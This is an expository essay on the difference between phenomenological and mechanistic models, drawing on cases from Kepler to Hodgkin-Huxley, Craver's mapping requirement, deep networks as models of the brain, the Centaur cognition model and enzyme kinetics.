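# Phenomenological and mechanistic explanation of learned models, and what domain theory adds to deep networks

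## What do "phenomenological" and "mechanistic" mean when applied to a learned model?

A phenomenological model captures the regularities that people can observe in a system without representing what produces them. A mechanistic model has parts and operations that stand for the parts and processes behind those regularities. Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion are phenomenological. In the early 1600s, he used Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions to find that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, that it speeds up as it nears the sun, and that the square of its period *T* is proportional to the cube of *a*, half the long axis of its orbit. An astronomer can use these rules to predict where Mars will be next spring, but they don't represent what makes it move that way. Isaac Newton's 1687 theory is mechanistic because it includes the force behind the motion.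 The sun and a planet attract each other with a force *F* = *GMm*/*r*², where *M* and *m* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this force and Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration.

Newton's law also yields *T*² = 4π²*a*³/(*GM*) for a planet much lighter than the sun, so the constant in Kepler's rule about periods depends on the mass of the central body. Jupiter's moons follow the same rule with a different constant. Someone with only Kepler's rules would have to measure that constant, but Newton's law relates it to Jupiter's mass. When a third body pulls a planet off its ellipse, Newton's law can account for this by adding another force to the sum, but Kepler's rules have no term for it.

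A learned model is one whose parameters a computer has set by fitting data. The most prominent learned models today are deep neural networks, which people have usually classed as phenomenological, like Kepler's laws. In *Modular Mechanistic Networks*, Dobnik and Kelleher (2018) call neural networks the traditional "paradigmatic example of a phenomenological model", but argue that a designer can make a network more mechanistic by building domain theory into its architecture. Domain theory here means prior knowledge of which entities, relations and laws operate in a subject area. Whether Dobnik and Kelleher are right depends a good deal on what "phenomenological" and "mechanistic" mean, and each word has more than one current meaning.

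### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar pieces called units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function *f*:

activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A "deep" network has many layers. The architecture is the fixed layout of the layers, any larger modules and the connections between them. A designer chooses it before training starts. The weights usually begin as random numbers.

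Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, such as the average squared difference between predicted and recorded positions. Backpropagation calculates how the loss *L* would respond to a slight change in each weight. The training program then moves each weight in the direction that lowers *L*, replacing *w* with *w* − *η*·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step, and repeats the process many times. In an ordinary network, nobody decides what any particular unit should represent.

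Data alone never determine a single function, since infinitely many curves pass through the same set of points. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to favor some inferences over others when the data allow several. Much of that bias comes from the architecture. In a convolutional network, a design that came out of image processing, groups of units share the same weights and apply them across the whole image, so the network can detect a feature in every corner once it has learned to detect it in one. A fully connected network, where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, has no such constraint and would have to learn from examples that the same feature can appear in different places.

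### Observables only, or independent of theory?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives two main definitions of a phenomenological model. The more common one, which it credits to the philosopher Alisa Bokulich, is a model that represents only the observable properties of its target system (the part of the world the model is about) and postulates no hidden mechanisms. The other, which Ernan McMullin proposed in 1968, is a model that is independent of theory.

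McMullin's criterion runs into trouble with the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, a stock example of a phenomenological model. The model treats a nucleus as though it were a drop of charged fluid. For a nucleus with *A* protons and neutrons in all, of which *Z* are protons, the energy binding it together comes out roughly as

*E* = *a*₁*A* − *a*₂*A*^(2/3) − *a*₃*Z*²/*A*^(1/3)

The *a*₁ term grows with the drop's volume. The *a*₂ term is a penalty for its surface, where particles have fewer neighbours to hold them, and the *a*₃ term is the electrical repulsion among the protons. Physicists get the three coefficients by fitting measured nuclear masses, and later versions add quantum corrections. The form of the equation, however, draws on theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surface tension belongs to hydrodynamics and charge to electrodynamics. If phenomenological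 models had to be independent of theory, the liquid-drop model would not qualify, and neither would many other models that borrow individual laws without following from any theory as a whole. Borrowing these laws also does not make the model a consequence of quantum mechanics, the theory that governs nuclei. In *Scientific Models and the Semantic View of Scientific Theories*, Portides (2005) examined the hypothesis behind the model's construction and concluded that it is not a model of quantum mechanics in the sense that one influential philosophical account of theories requires.

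The observables-only definition works better for the liquid-drop model, though not perfectly, because nobody has ever observed the surface tension of a nucleus. The model counts as phenomenological only if we read the drop as an aid to calculation. Physicists do read it that way, since they know that a nucleus is a quantum-mechanical collection of particles. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the classification depend on what the model's users take its terms to stand for, as well as on the equation.

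Biro (1966), in *Phenomenology and Model Construction in the History of Physics*, traces physicists' use of "phenomenological" to Ernst Mach, who in the 1890s wanted a physics "free from hypotheses" that would only describe experimental results. This usage is unrelated to phenomenology, the philosophical movement around Edmund Husserl that studies the structure of conscious experience. Modeling a phenomenon also does not make a model phenomenological, because mechanistic models can also model phenomena. Philosophers of science apply "phenomenon" to any stable, general feature of the world that interests scientists, from the decay of alpha particles to the growth of a rabbit population.

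### Where a model comes from and what it represents

The competing definitions rest on two separate distinctions. One is about origin, whether the modeller started from theory or from data. The other is about content, whether the model represents hidden parts and processes or only observable quantities. Everyday usage tends to conflate the two. Cashaback, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *NSF DARE*, a paper on computer models for neurological rehabilitation, define mechanistic models as those that describe "from first principles" the mechanisms linking inputs to outputs, which combines a criterion of origin with one of content. They define phenomenological models as direct mappings from input to output. They also class deep learning as data-driven and hold that data-driven methods pick out predictive features without modelling the underlying processes. That inference is safe for a regression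 on a handful of variables, but it is a contestable assumption for a network with millions of weights.

The history of the hydrogen spectrum shows how a formula can keep its shape while its content changes. Glowing hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. In 1884 Johann Jakob Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher who liked number puzzles, found by trial and error that λ = *B*·*m*²/(*m*² − 4), with *B* = 364.56 nanometres, reproduces them. Put in *m* = 3 and the result is 656.2 nanometres, the red line; the numbers from 3 to 10 yield all four visible lines and four ultraviolet ones. Janne Rydberg and Walther Ritz later generalised this to

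1/λ = *R*(1/*n*₁² − 1/*n*₂²)

Wilholt (2005), in *Explaining Models*, notes that for Rydberg the whole numbers *n*₁ and *n*₂ were calculating devices with no physical meaning. In Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, they label the stable states an electron can occupy, and each spectral line is the light the atom emits when its electron drops from state *n*₂ to state *n*₁. Bohr could also calculate *R*, until then a measured constant, as *R* = 2π²*me*⁴/(*ch*³), where *m* and *e* are the electron's mass and charge, *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. The result matched the measured value very well.

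Wilholt classifies models by how they were built. He calls a model phenomenological if its construction began with measurements and drew on relatively little theory. The philosopher Margaret Morrison had objected that the models people call phenomenological are not free of theory, and that theoretical models describe reality too. Wilholt accepts both points but holds that the direction of construction is still worth marking. His own case study suggests that this direction can be mixed, however. Bohr's model of the atom is a textbook theoretical model, but Bohr began by assuming the form of Rydberg's formula, which came from fitting a curve to data, and neither the theory he had nor the known facts about atoms justified the assumption.

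The distinction between a model's origin and its content matters because the two do not always go together. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the electrical impulse in a nerve fibre rest on basic laws of physics and chemistry. Yet Bokulich (2017) recounts in *Models and Explanation* that the philosopher Carl Craver classes the model as merely phenomenological, because it did not accurately describe the details of the underlying mechanism. In this literature, a mechanism consists of components, their activities and their organisation. Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen their expressions for how charged particles cross the nerve membrane by fitting recordings, and the channels that let the particles through were discovered only later.

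A more deliberate example comes from cell biology. In *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, Transtrum and Qiu (2016) began with a 48-parameter model of the reactions by which a cell responds to a growth factor. They then removed, step by step, the parameters that measurements of the behaviour would constrain least. This left one number, τ, which measures how quickly the system responds relative to how quickly it recovers. The reduced model describes only the overall behaviour, and they call it phenomenological, though they derived it entirely from a mechanistic one. They can still write τ in terms of reaction rates and concentrations, so the reduced model remains linked to the hidden parts.

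Vito Volterra's 1926 model of fish in the Adriatic goes the other way. With *V* for the number of prey and *P* for the number of predators, it states that

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

where *r* is the prey's birth rate, *m* the predators' death rate, and *a* and *b* govern how often predators eat and how much they gain by it. Volterra took nothing from evolutionary theory or any other biological theory; he had what fishermen knew, plus mathematics. By McMullin's criterion the model is phenomenological. But its terms stand for breeding, eating and dying, the very processes that make the numbers rise and fall, and from them Volterra could derive that killing both species at the same rate shifts the balance towards the prey. That accounted for an oddity in the catches: when the First World War halted most fishing, the share of predators went up.

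An ordinary deep network is phenomenological in origin, because training fitted its weights to data. Whether its content is mechanistic is an open question, because the training procedure neither forces a group of activations to track a hidden cause nor prevents it. Dobnik and Kelleher define the terms mainly by origin: phenomenological models come from fitting observed correlations, and mechanistic models come from a theory of how the features of a domain interact. By that definition, a network that a designer has divided into modules according to a theory is more mechanistic than an ordinary one even before training. Its content may still not be mechanistic, because a module that the designer labelled "find the object" may do something else after training.

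The choice of definition affects what we can expect theory to contribute. Dobnik and Kelleher say that mechanistic models should do better when data are scarce, because the theory narrows the solutions that training has to search. They also say that researchers can use these models to test the theory, because an accurate model is evidence that the theory is correct. A model can need less data simply because its design came from the theory, but its accuracy supports the theory only if the trained model works as the theory describes, since a network could reach accurate answers some other way.

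The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" are also used in opposite ways. Dobnik and Kelleher call mechanistic modelling "top-down", because theory comes first and data then fill in the parameters, and they call data-driven modelling "bottom-up". Systems biologists commonly reverse the labels. Their bottom-up models are the mechanistic ones, which start from molecules and reactions and work up to the behaviour of the cell, while their top-down models start from measurements of the whole. The difference is only in terminology, since "top" means theory for Dobnik and Kelleher and the whole system for the biologists, but a reader who misses it will get the claims backwards.

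### The world and the network

Suppose a network predicts the position of Mars. An astronomer may hope to use it to explain something about the solar system, such as why Mars periodically appears to reverse its course across the sky. An engineer may instead want to explain the network itself and know why it produced this coordinate and not another. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the other.

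For the engineer, the network is itself a target system, with units, weights and activations as its parts. Every network has a mechanism in this sense, even one that only fits a smooth curve to old observations. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, takes its name from this use of the word. Explaining how a network works would not make it a mechanistic model of anything outside it. Researchers might trace every step of the Mars predictor and find an elaborate version of Kepler's ellipses, with no quantity that represents a force. They would then have a mechanistic explanation of the network and a phenomenological model of the planet. It is also possible that the network calculates something like Newton's force and nobody has yet found where.

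Older complaints about neural networks in cognitive science fall on both sides of this distinction. One, reported by Dobnik and Kelleher, is about the network itself, whose workings are hard to analyse in terms of the domain's own theory. The other is about the mind that the network is supposed to model. The psychologist Dominic Massaro argued that networks are so adaptable that, with suitable data and enough time and computing power, one could learn mappings that support a given theory of cognition and also mappings that contradict it. A psychologist could then infer very little about how people do something from a network's success at reproducing it. Better tools for looking inside networks would partly address the first complaint but not Massaro's, because a psychologist could understand a network completely and still have no reason to think that a human mind works the same way.

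## When does a model that reproduces behaviour also explain it?

Mechanist philosophers hold that a model that reproduces a system's behaviour explains it only if the model also describes the parts responsible, how they act and how they are organised. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that a model of a rooster's daily rhythm would reliably predict the sunrise but not explain it, because roosters do not make the sun rise. He says the same of Balmer's formula for the hydrogen spectrum and of Ptolemy's scheme of circles upon circles for predicting where the planets appear in the sky.

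Craver concedes that more examples would not persuade someone who thinks that predicting the planets that well is explaining them. His own argument is about control, and it draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which an explanation lets people answer questions about what would happen if things were different. A model that only summarises behaviour lets them answer some of these questions, but a model of the mechanism also shows why a regularity holds, and therefore when it will fail.

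Craver illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap in the floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, which left the trap overhead and harmless, they still inserted the stick at the far end. They seem to have learned where to insert the stick relative to the peanut, but nothing about what the trap did.

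A model can also describe the wrong mechanism. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way. In Craver's terms, a "how-possibly" model is a conjecture about parts that could produce a behaviour, and a "how-actually" model describes the parts that actually produce it. He calls an incomplete description of a mechanism a "sketch". The gaps in a sketch can be hard to see, because words such as "encode" and "process" often fill them without adding detail about what happens.

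### The equation for the nerve impulse

Craver's main case is Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, which won them a Nobel Prize. A resting nerve cell has a voltage of about −60 to −70 millivolts across its membrane. During an impulse the membrane briefly lets ions (charged atoms) through. Sodium rushes in and drives the voltage up to roughly +35 millivolts, and then potassium flows out and brings it back down. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and its Application to Conduction*, wrote the total current *I* through a patch of membrane as

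*I* = *C*·d*V*/d*t* + *g*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *g*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

Here *V* is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. The second is the potassium current, which is driven by the voltage *V* − *V*ₖ and is zero when potassium is in balance across the membrane. The membrane's maximum potassium conductance, or current per unit of driving voltage, is *g*ₖ, and *n*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that conductance is available. The sodium term works the same way but has two variables. When the voltage rises, *m* increases quickly and lets sodium in, while *h* falls more slowly and shuts off the flow. The last term is a small leak of chloride and other ions.

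The variables *n*, *m* and *h* each follow an equation of the form

d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *βn*

where the rates *α* and *β* depend only on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley found these rates by experiment on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They held the membrane at a series of fixed voltages, a technique called the voltage clamp, recorded how the currents changed over time, and chose equations that fitted the curves. The fourth power of *n* is there because the membrane's capacity to pass potassium rises after a delay but falls without one, and the fourth power of a simple exponential behaves like that. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better. They decided that the improvement was not worth the extra complication.

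They then used the fitted equations to calculate behaviour they had not fitted. To calculate a travelling impulse, they had to guess its speed, and the calculated voltage diverged towards infinity unless the guess was right, in which case it returned to rest. The model gave the shape, size and speed of the impulse with fair accuracy, along with the threshold for setting one off and the period afterwards when the nerve is hard to excite again. They took all the constants from the clamp records and adjusted none of them to improve these results.

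This is a much harder test than fitting a curve, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to take the agreement as evidence that the equations were more than "an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the nerve's behaviour equally well. In the mechanism they had in mind, sodium can cross the membrane only where three activating particles have moved into place and no blocking particle has, and *m*³*h* is the probability of finding such a spot. But they denied that the equations' success was evidence for this mechanism.

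They had reason to be careful, because their previous hypothesis had also matched some of the data. They had supposed that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule. The predicted relation between current and voltage agreed reasonably well with what they measured a fifth of a millisecond after a change in voltage. But given how long the sodium current takes to reach its peak, the hypothesis also predicted a large outward current before the inward one. Their recordings showed no sign of it, so they gave up that version of the carrier hypothesis.

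Hodgkin and Huxley's text only partly supports Craver's conclusion that their equations do not explain the impulse and that they agreed. Directly after the warning, they say they consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of effects they had calculated. So they thought they had explained the impulse by the permeability changes, but had not explained the changes themselves. Craver comes close to this view in his more careful statements, where he says that at least the equations for *n*, *m* and *h* are phenomenological, and that the background knowledge of membranes and ions amounts to a partial explanation. Judging the model only as a whole obscures the fact that the same equation can explain one thing and merely describe another.

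Other researchers supplied the missing part. Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through gated protein pores, which they called channels. Hille recalled that between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists stood up at meetings and asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Biologists later isolated the proteins, sequenced them, blocked them with drugs and recorded from them one at a time.

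Craver draws on this history to identify several signs that a part in a model is real. The part has a stable set of properties, and techniques that rely on different assumptions all detect it. Researchers can use it to change other things in the system. It exists under the conditions that matter, not only in a contrived experiment. It is also relevant to the behaviour being explained, so altering or removing it changes what the whole system does.

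A mechanism's side effects can also help distinguish it from its rivals. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley reasoned that if charged particles moved inside the membrane, they should carry a small current. They found none, and could say only that any such current was unlikely to exceed a few per cent of the peak sodium current. Researchers later measured this movement of charge, which Craver says apparently plays no role in the nerve's electrical activity. A modeller who only wants to reproduce the impulse can therefore leave it out, but one who wants to know how sodium channels open has to account for it.

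### How closely must a model map onto the mechanism?

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this view into a rule, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. It has two conditions, which Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, reproduces in full:

- The variables in the model correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
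- The dependencies among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

It is less clear how much of the model has to correspond to something real. In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2013) points out that one can reasonably read this wording as applying to every variable, which would rule out any model with a dummy variable or a parameter that has no physical meaning. In a separate 2011 paper, David Kaplan wrote instead that a model explains "to the extent that" the two conditions hold, and required only one variable and one dependency to correspond to something real.

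On the strict reading, Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations fail the requirement, because nobody at the time could say what *m* and *h* stood for. On Kaplan's reading they pass easily, because the voltage and the ionic currents are real and one drives the other. But almost any model with some physics in it would also pass on that reading, so the requirement would do little to separate explanations from descriptions.

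Kaplan adds a second principle, that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Chirimuuta calls this "more details the better". Craver had been more guarded in 2006, when he wrote that a complete description of a mechanism would be useless to human beings and that the right amount of detail depends on the question. Much of the criticism of 3M actually applies to Kaplan's second principle.

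### Explanations that leave details out

Chirimuuta's example comes from vision. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond strongly to a bar at one orientation, say vertical. If an experimenter lays a horizontal bar over the vertical one, the response drops, although the horizontal bar alone would hardly affect the cell. In 1992 David Heeger accounted for this with a model in which each neuron's response is divided by the activity of its neighbours:

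response = *E*ᵢ / (*σ*² + Σ*E*)

*E*ᵢ is the neuron's own drive, Σ*E* is the summed drive of the local population, including the neuron itself, and *σ*² sets the contrast at which the response levels off. If *σ*² is 2 and the vertical bar gives the neuron a drive of 8 while its neighbours are silent, the response is 8/(2 + 8), or 0.8. Adding a horizontal bar that gives the neighbours a drive of 10 lowers the response to 8/(2 + 8 + 10), or 0.4, even though the neuron's own drive is still 8.

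A mechanist would expect the next step to be finding out how the cells carry out the division. In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini proposed that a form of inhibition does it, but when experimenters blocked that inhibition with a drug, the suppression remained. Researchers later found that the same formula applies in the smell systems of invertebrates, the retina, the auditory cortex and elsewhere, with good evidence that different cellular processes carry it out in different places. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger were calling it a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that the brain reuses. Chirimuuta argues that anyone who insisted on the cellular details would miss this shared computation.

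She makes two points of unequal strength. The first, that adding detail does not always improve an explanation, is convincing, but it does not refute most of the mechanist position. As she notes, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defend mechanistic explanations that deliberately leave out most of the biology. Heeger's formula still has terms for one cell's drive and for the activity around it, and experimenters can test the relation between them by changing one and watching the other. Wajnerman Paz (2017) similarly accepts that canonical computations call for more than one kind of explanation, but argues that they are compatible with some of the mechanists' generalisations.

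Her second point is that a neuroscientist may want to know why a brain area performs this computation rather than another. The answer may be that division makes efficient use of a neuron's limited range of responses. A full account of the cell's chemistry would not answer this, just as an account of how hormones produce the differences between the sexes doesn't explain what those differences are for. Mechanists can fairly reply that this is a new question and not a better answer to theirs, but they then give up Kaplan's claim that every explanatory model in computational neuroscience is mechanistic.

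Ross points to the same weakness by asking why very different nerve cells behave alike. In 1948 Hodgkin sorted nerve cells from crabs by how they respond to a steady current. Class I cells begin firing very slowly and speed up smoothly as the current increases, while class II cells start abruptly at a higher rate. Biologists have since found class I behaviour in rat and crustacean neurons and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex, although these cells differ enormously in their parts. There are more than a hundred molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel.

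The answer Ross defends rests on a theorem that Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved in 1986. Models of class I neurons all go from rest to repeated firing through the same kind of mathematical transition. Ermentrout and Kopell showed that every model in a broad family with this transition can be converted, by a continuous change of variables, into one equation:

*θ*′ = (1 − cos *θ*) + (1 + cos *θ*)*r*

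The variable *θ* is a position on a circle, and each full lap stands for one impulse. The input is *r*. When *r* is negative, the right-hand side is zero at two points on the circle, and the neuron comes to rest at one of them. When *r* is positive, the right-hand side is always above zero, so *θ* keeps going round. Substituting *u* = tan(*θ*/2) turns the equation into *u*′ = *u*² + *r*, which means that each lap takes π/√*r* units of the model's time. The firing rate is therefore √*r*/π, which rises smoothly from zero as *r* increases, as in a class I neuron.

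Nothing in this equation corresponds to a channel or an ion. Ross argues that it fails 3M, since *r* is an external input and *θ* describes the behaviour of the whole cell. Kaplan and Craver had already written that observing a similar pattern in other systems "does nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain in the first place". Ross answers that in this case the pattern is the phenomenon. An account of the channels in a rat neuron would explain why that neuron is in class I, but not why so many other neurons are too.

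I think Ross is right about the question, but her argument supports purely behavioural models less than it may seem to. She grants that someone who had only the equation for *θ* might only be describing or predicting. The explanation requires both the equation and the proof that the details of the different neurons drop out. That proof starts from models of those neurons, and researchers built many of these models, including Hodgkin and Huxley's, from knowledge of membranes and currents.

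In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) generalise the idea beyond neuroscience. One of their examples is a toy fluid whose particles sit on a grid of hexagons and each move in one of six directions. When particles collide with a total momentum of zero, their directions turn by 60 degrees. Real water doesn't work this way, but with thousands of particles and some smoothing, the toy's overall motion closely resembles that of a real fluid. Batterman and Rice argue that the toy explains fluid flow because there is a separate account of why its differences from water don't matter, not because it shares features with water.

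That account relies on renormalisation, a method physicists use to remove detail from a model step by step. A simple version starts with a grid of particles, each pointing up or down. The physicist replaces every block of four with one particle pointing in the majority direction, rescales the grid and repeats. Systems that end up in the same state after many rounds belong to the same class, however different they were at the start. In every member of the class for fluids, each particle affects only its neighbours, the number of particles and the total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special.

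Those three features do seem to be explanatory. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, argues that Batterman and Rice's account risks becoming the kind they reject, in which a model explains by sharing the right features with its target. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, adds that renormalisation shows that certain details are irrelevant but not why. For instance, some liquid crystals don't flow like water because their rod-shaped particles favour particular directions, and finding that out requires investigating liquid crystals.

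Povich's defence of shared features also limits what mechanists can claim, however. On his account, a model explains by representing what the phenomenon depends on, and the dependence need not be causal. A fluid's behaviour can depend on the fact that no direction in it is special, for example, and that fact is hardly a component of a mechanism. Povich accepts that purely mechanistic accounts probably cannot cover such models. So 3M looks like a good test for explanations of how a particular system produces its behaviour, but a poor test for explanation in general. But none of the critics discussed here shows that reproducing the behaviour is enough to explain it. Each of their examples also includes a reason for the computation, a proof, or a demonstration that certain details make no difference.

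### Can a neural network explain a brain or a mind?

A trained network leaves out most of the biology of the brain, as the equation for *θ* does, but usually nobody has derived the network from more detailed models or proved that the omissions are harmless. Massaro's objection about the adaptability of networks also still stands. He supported it in *Some Criticisms of Connectionist Models of Human Performance* (1988) by showing that networks with a hidden layer could learn artificial results generated by psychological theories that contradict one another.

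But the objection depends on how the network came to fit the data. Hodgkin and Huxley's calculation of the impulse tested their model because they had fixed the constants on other data, so the result could have been wrong. A network can face a similar test. Researchers have trained networks only to recognise objects in photographs, using no brain recordings, and then compared their internal activations with recordings from the visual systems of monkeys that looked at the same pictures. In the best-known results, from Daniel Yamins and colleagues in 2014, the later layers best predicted the responses of neurons in a late visual area, while intermediate layers were better at predicting those in an earlier area.

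Rosa Cao and Yamins build on such results in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience: Part 1* (2024), where they argue that some networks are mechanistic models of the brain under a revised version of 3M, which they call 3M++. It first requires a level of description that leaves out a great deal but is complete enough for the model to run, taking in real stimuli and producing responses. It also requires a mapping between model and brain that follows the same principles scientists use to map one animal's brain onto another's. Neuroscientists already have to compare populations of cells because no neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in another. Cao and Yamins see no reason to require a closer match between a network and a brain than between the brains of two monkeys.

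That is a sensible standard for the first half of 3M, the correspondence of parts. The second half requires matching causal relations, for which predicted activity is weaker evidence. Researchers commonly predict a recorded neuron's activity from a weighted sum of many network units, with the weights fitted to the recordings, which brings back some of the flexibility Massaro complained of. Craver's signs of a real part suggest a tougher test, disturbing the network's units and the corresponding brain cells in the same way and checking whether the behaviour of both changes similarly.

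In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a network to its target, which she calls link uncertainty, limits what the network can teach people about the world more than its complexity or opacity does. A network that detects skin cancer in photographs has a good deal of such evidence behind it, because doctors already know that the look of a mole is connected with disease. An equally opaque network said to infer people's sexual orientation from pictures of their faces has very little, and its accuracy may reflect grooming or the angle of the camera.

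Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that her conclusion depends on what "understanding" means. She may be right in a weak sense of the word, but then her claim is modest. They argue that if understanding a phenomenon requires being able to explain it, then a poor grasp of the network does hinder that understanding.

The nerve impulse supports part of each position. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations were completely transparent, but they left the permeability changes unexplained because evidence about the membrane was lacking, which supports Sullivan's point. But later researchers could also learn from the equations what to look for, such as something that opens quickly and something else that blocks more slowly. A scientist with an opaque network has no such guide. Even plenty of evidence linking moles to cancer cannot show which feature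 of a mole the network has picked up. A scientist has to know what the network responds to before collecting evidence for a link, so Räz and Beisbart seem to have the better argument about explanation.

### Centaur

These disagreements also apply to Centaur, a recent large-scale model of human behaviour that Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on data from 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and much else, with more than 60,000 participants making over ten million choices. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones to predict what each participant would do next.

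The researchers then tested Centaur on participants whose data had not been used to train it. It predicted their choices better than the unmodified language model did and, in almost every experiment, better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for the task. It kept its advantage when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure, and in some kinds of task missing from the training data. Fine-tuning also brought Centaur's internal activations closer to recordings of human brain activity, though it had never been trained to match them.

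By Craver's standards this is an unusually broad match to behaviour, and the critics mostly object to what Binz and colleagues inferred from it. Binz and colleagues had presented the model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Mark Orr and colleagues replied in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that it leads away from such a theory, towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. In *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues looked for tasks that people would fail and Centaur would not. Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits, whereas people can usually repeat back about seven. When prompted for reaction times, it could also produce values as short as one millisecond, far faster than any person can respond.

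These failures are informative because a mechanism should explain the limits of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Craver expects anyone who claims to understand the nerve impulse to be able to say why it stops when a poison blocks the sodium channels. A psychologist who explains how people remember digits should likewise be able to say why people can remember only about seven. Centaur can predict human answers in a memory experiment, but it does not seem to do so by using a memory with a human limit.

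Binz and colleagues partly answer this complaint in the *Nature* paper. They describe a model that predicts a wide range of behaviour as a first step towards a theory, and show how it might help with the next. In one experiment, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. The researchers asked another language model to propose a strategy to explain the choices, and turned its proposal into a simple formal model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model did not. These cases showed that people sometimes followed a better expert even when the other product had more favourable ratings. The researchers revised the simple model to weigh both considerations, and it then fitted the data about as well as Centaur while remaining simple enough to interpret.

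Centaur showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable at all, and so where the simple model could still be improved. The simple model is the candidate explanation, because it specifies considerations that people might really weigh, and a psychologist could test it by changing how reliable the experts are. Until someone does, it is a how-possibly model. It fits the choices closely, but Hodgkin and Huxley refused to count that kind of evidence in favour of their particles.

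## Is there a sharp line between the two kinds of model?

A mechanistic model can turn into a phenomenological one by degrees, and one of the oldest formulas in biochemistry shows how. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. In the standard scheme, an enzyme molecule E binds a molecule of substrate S, the substance it acts on, to form a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases the enzyme and a product P:

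E + S ⇌ C → E + P

By the law of mass action, each step runs at a rate proportional to the concentrations of the substances that take part in it. Writing concentrations in square brackets, Transtrum and Qiu start from four equations:

d[S]/d*t* = −*kf*[E][S] + *kr*[C]

d[E]/d*t* = −*kf*[E][S] + *kr*[C] + *kc*[C]

d[C]/d*t* = *kf*[E][S] − *kr*[C] − *kc*[C]

d[P]/d*t* = *kc*[C]

The constants *kf*, *kr* and *kc* set the speeds of binding, unbinding and making the product. Every term stands for something molecules do, so the model is plainly mechanistic.

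Now let binding and unbinding become very fast while their ratio, *Kd* = *kr*/*kf*, stays fixed. Dividing the first equation by *kr* gives

(1/*kr*)·d[S]/d*t* = [C] − [E][S]/*Kd*

As *kr* grows, the left side shrinks to zero, which leaves [C] = [E][S]/*Kd*. The total amount of enzyme, *E*₀, never changes, so [E] = *E*₀ − [C]. Substituting this and solving for [C] gives [C] = *E*₀[S]/(*Kd* + [S]), and the product therefore appears at the rate

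d[P]/d*t* = *kc*·*E*₀·[S]/(*Kd* + [S])

This is the Michaelis–Menten equation, which Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten published in 1913. The complex and the separate speeds of binding and unbinding no longer appear in it.

For finite speeds, a later version by George Briggs and J. B. S. Haldane is more accurate. They assumed that the amount of complex stays nearly constant, which is reasonable when there is little enzyme. Their formula has (*kr* + *kc*)/*kf* in place of *Kd*. With *E*₀ = 0.25, [S] = 1, *kc* = 1 and *Kd* always 0.5, it gives these rates:

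| *kf* | *kr* | Steady rate of product formation | Time for the complex to build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1000 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1563 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.1656 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.1666 | 0.0007 |
| infinite | infinite | 0.1667 | 0 |

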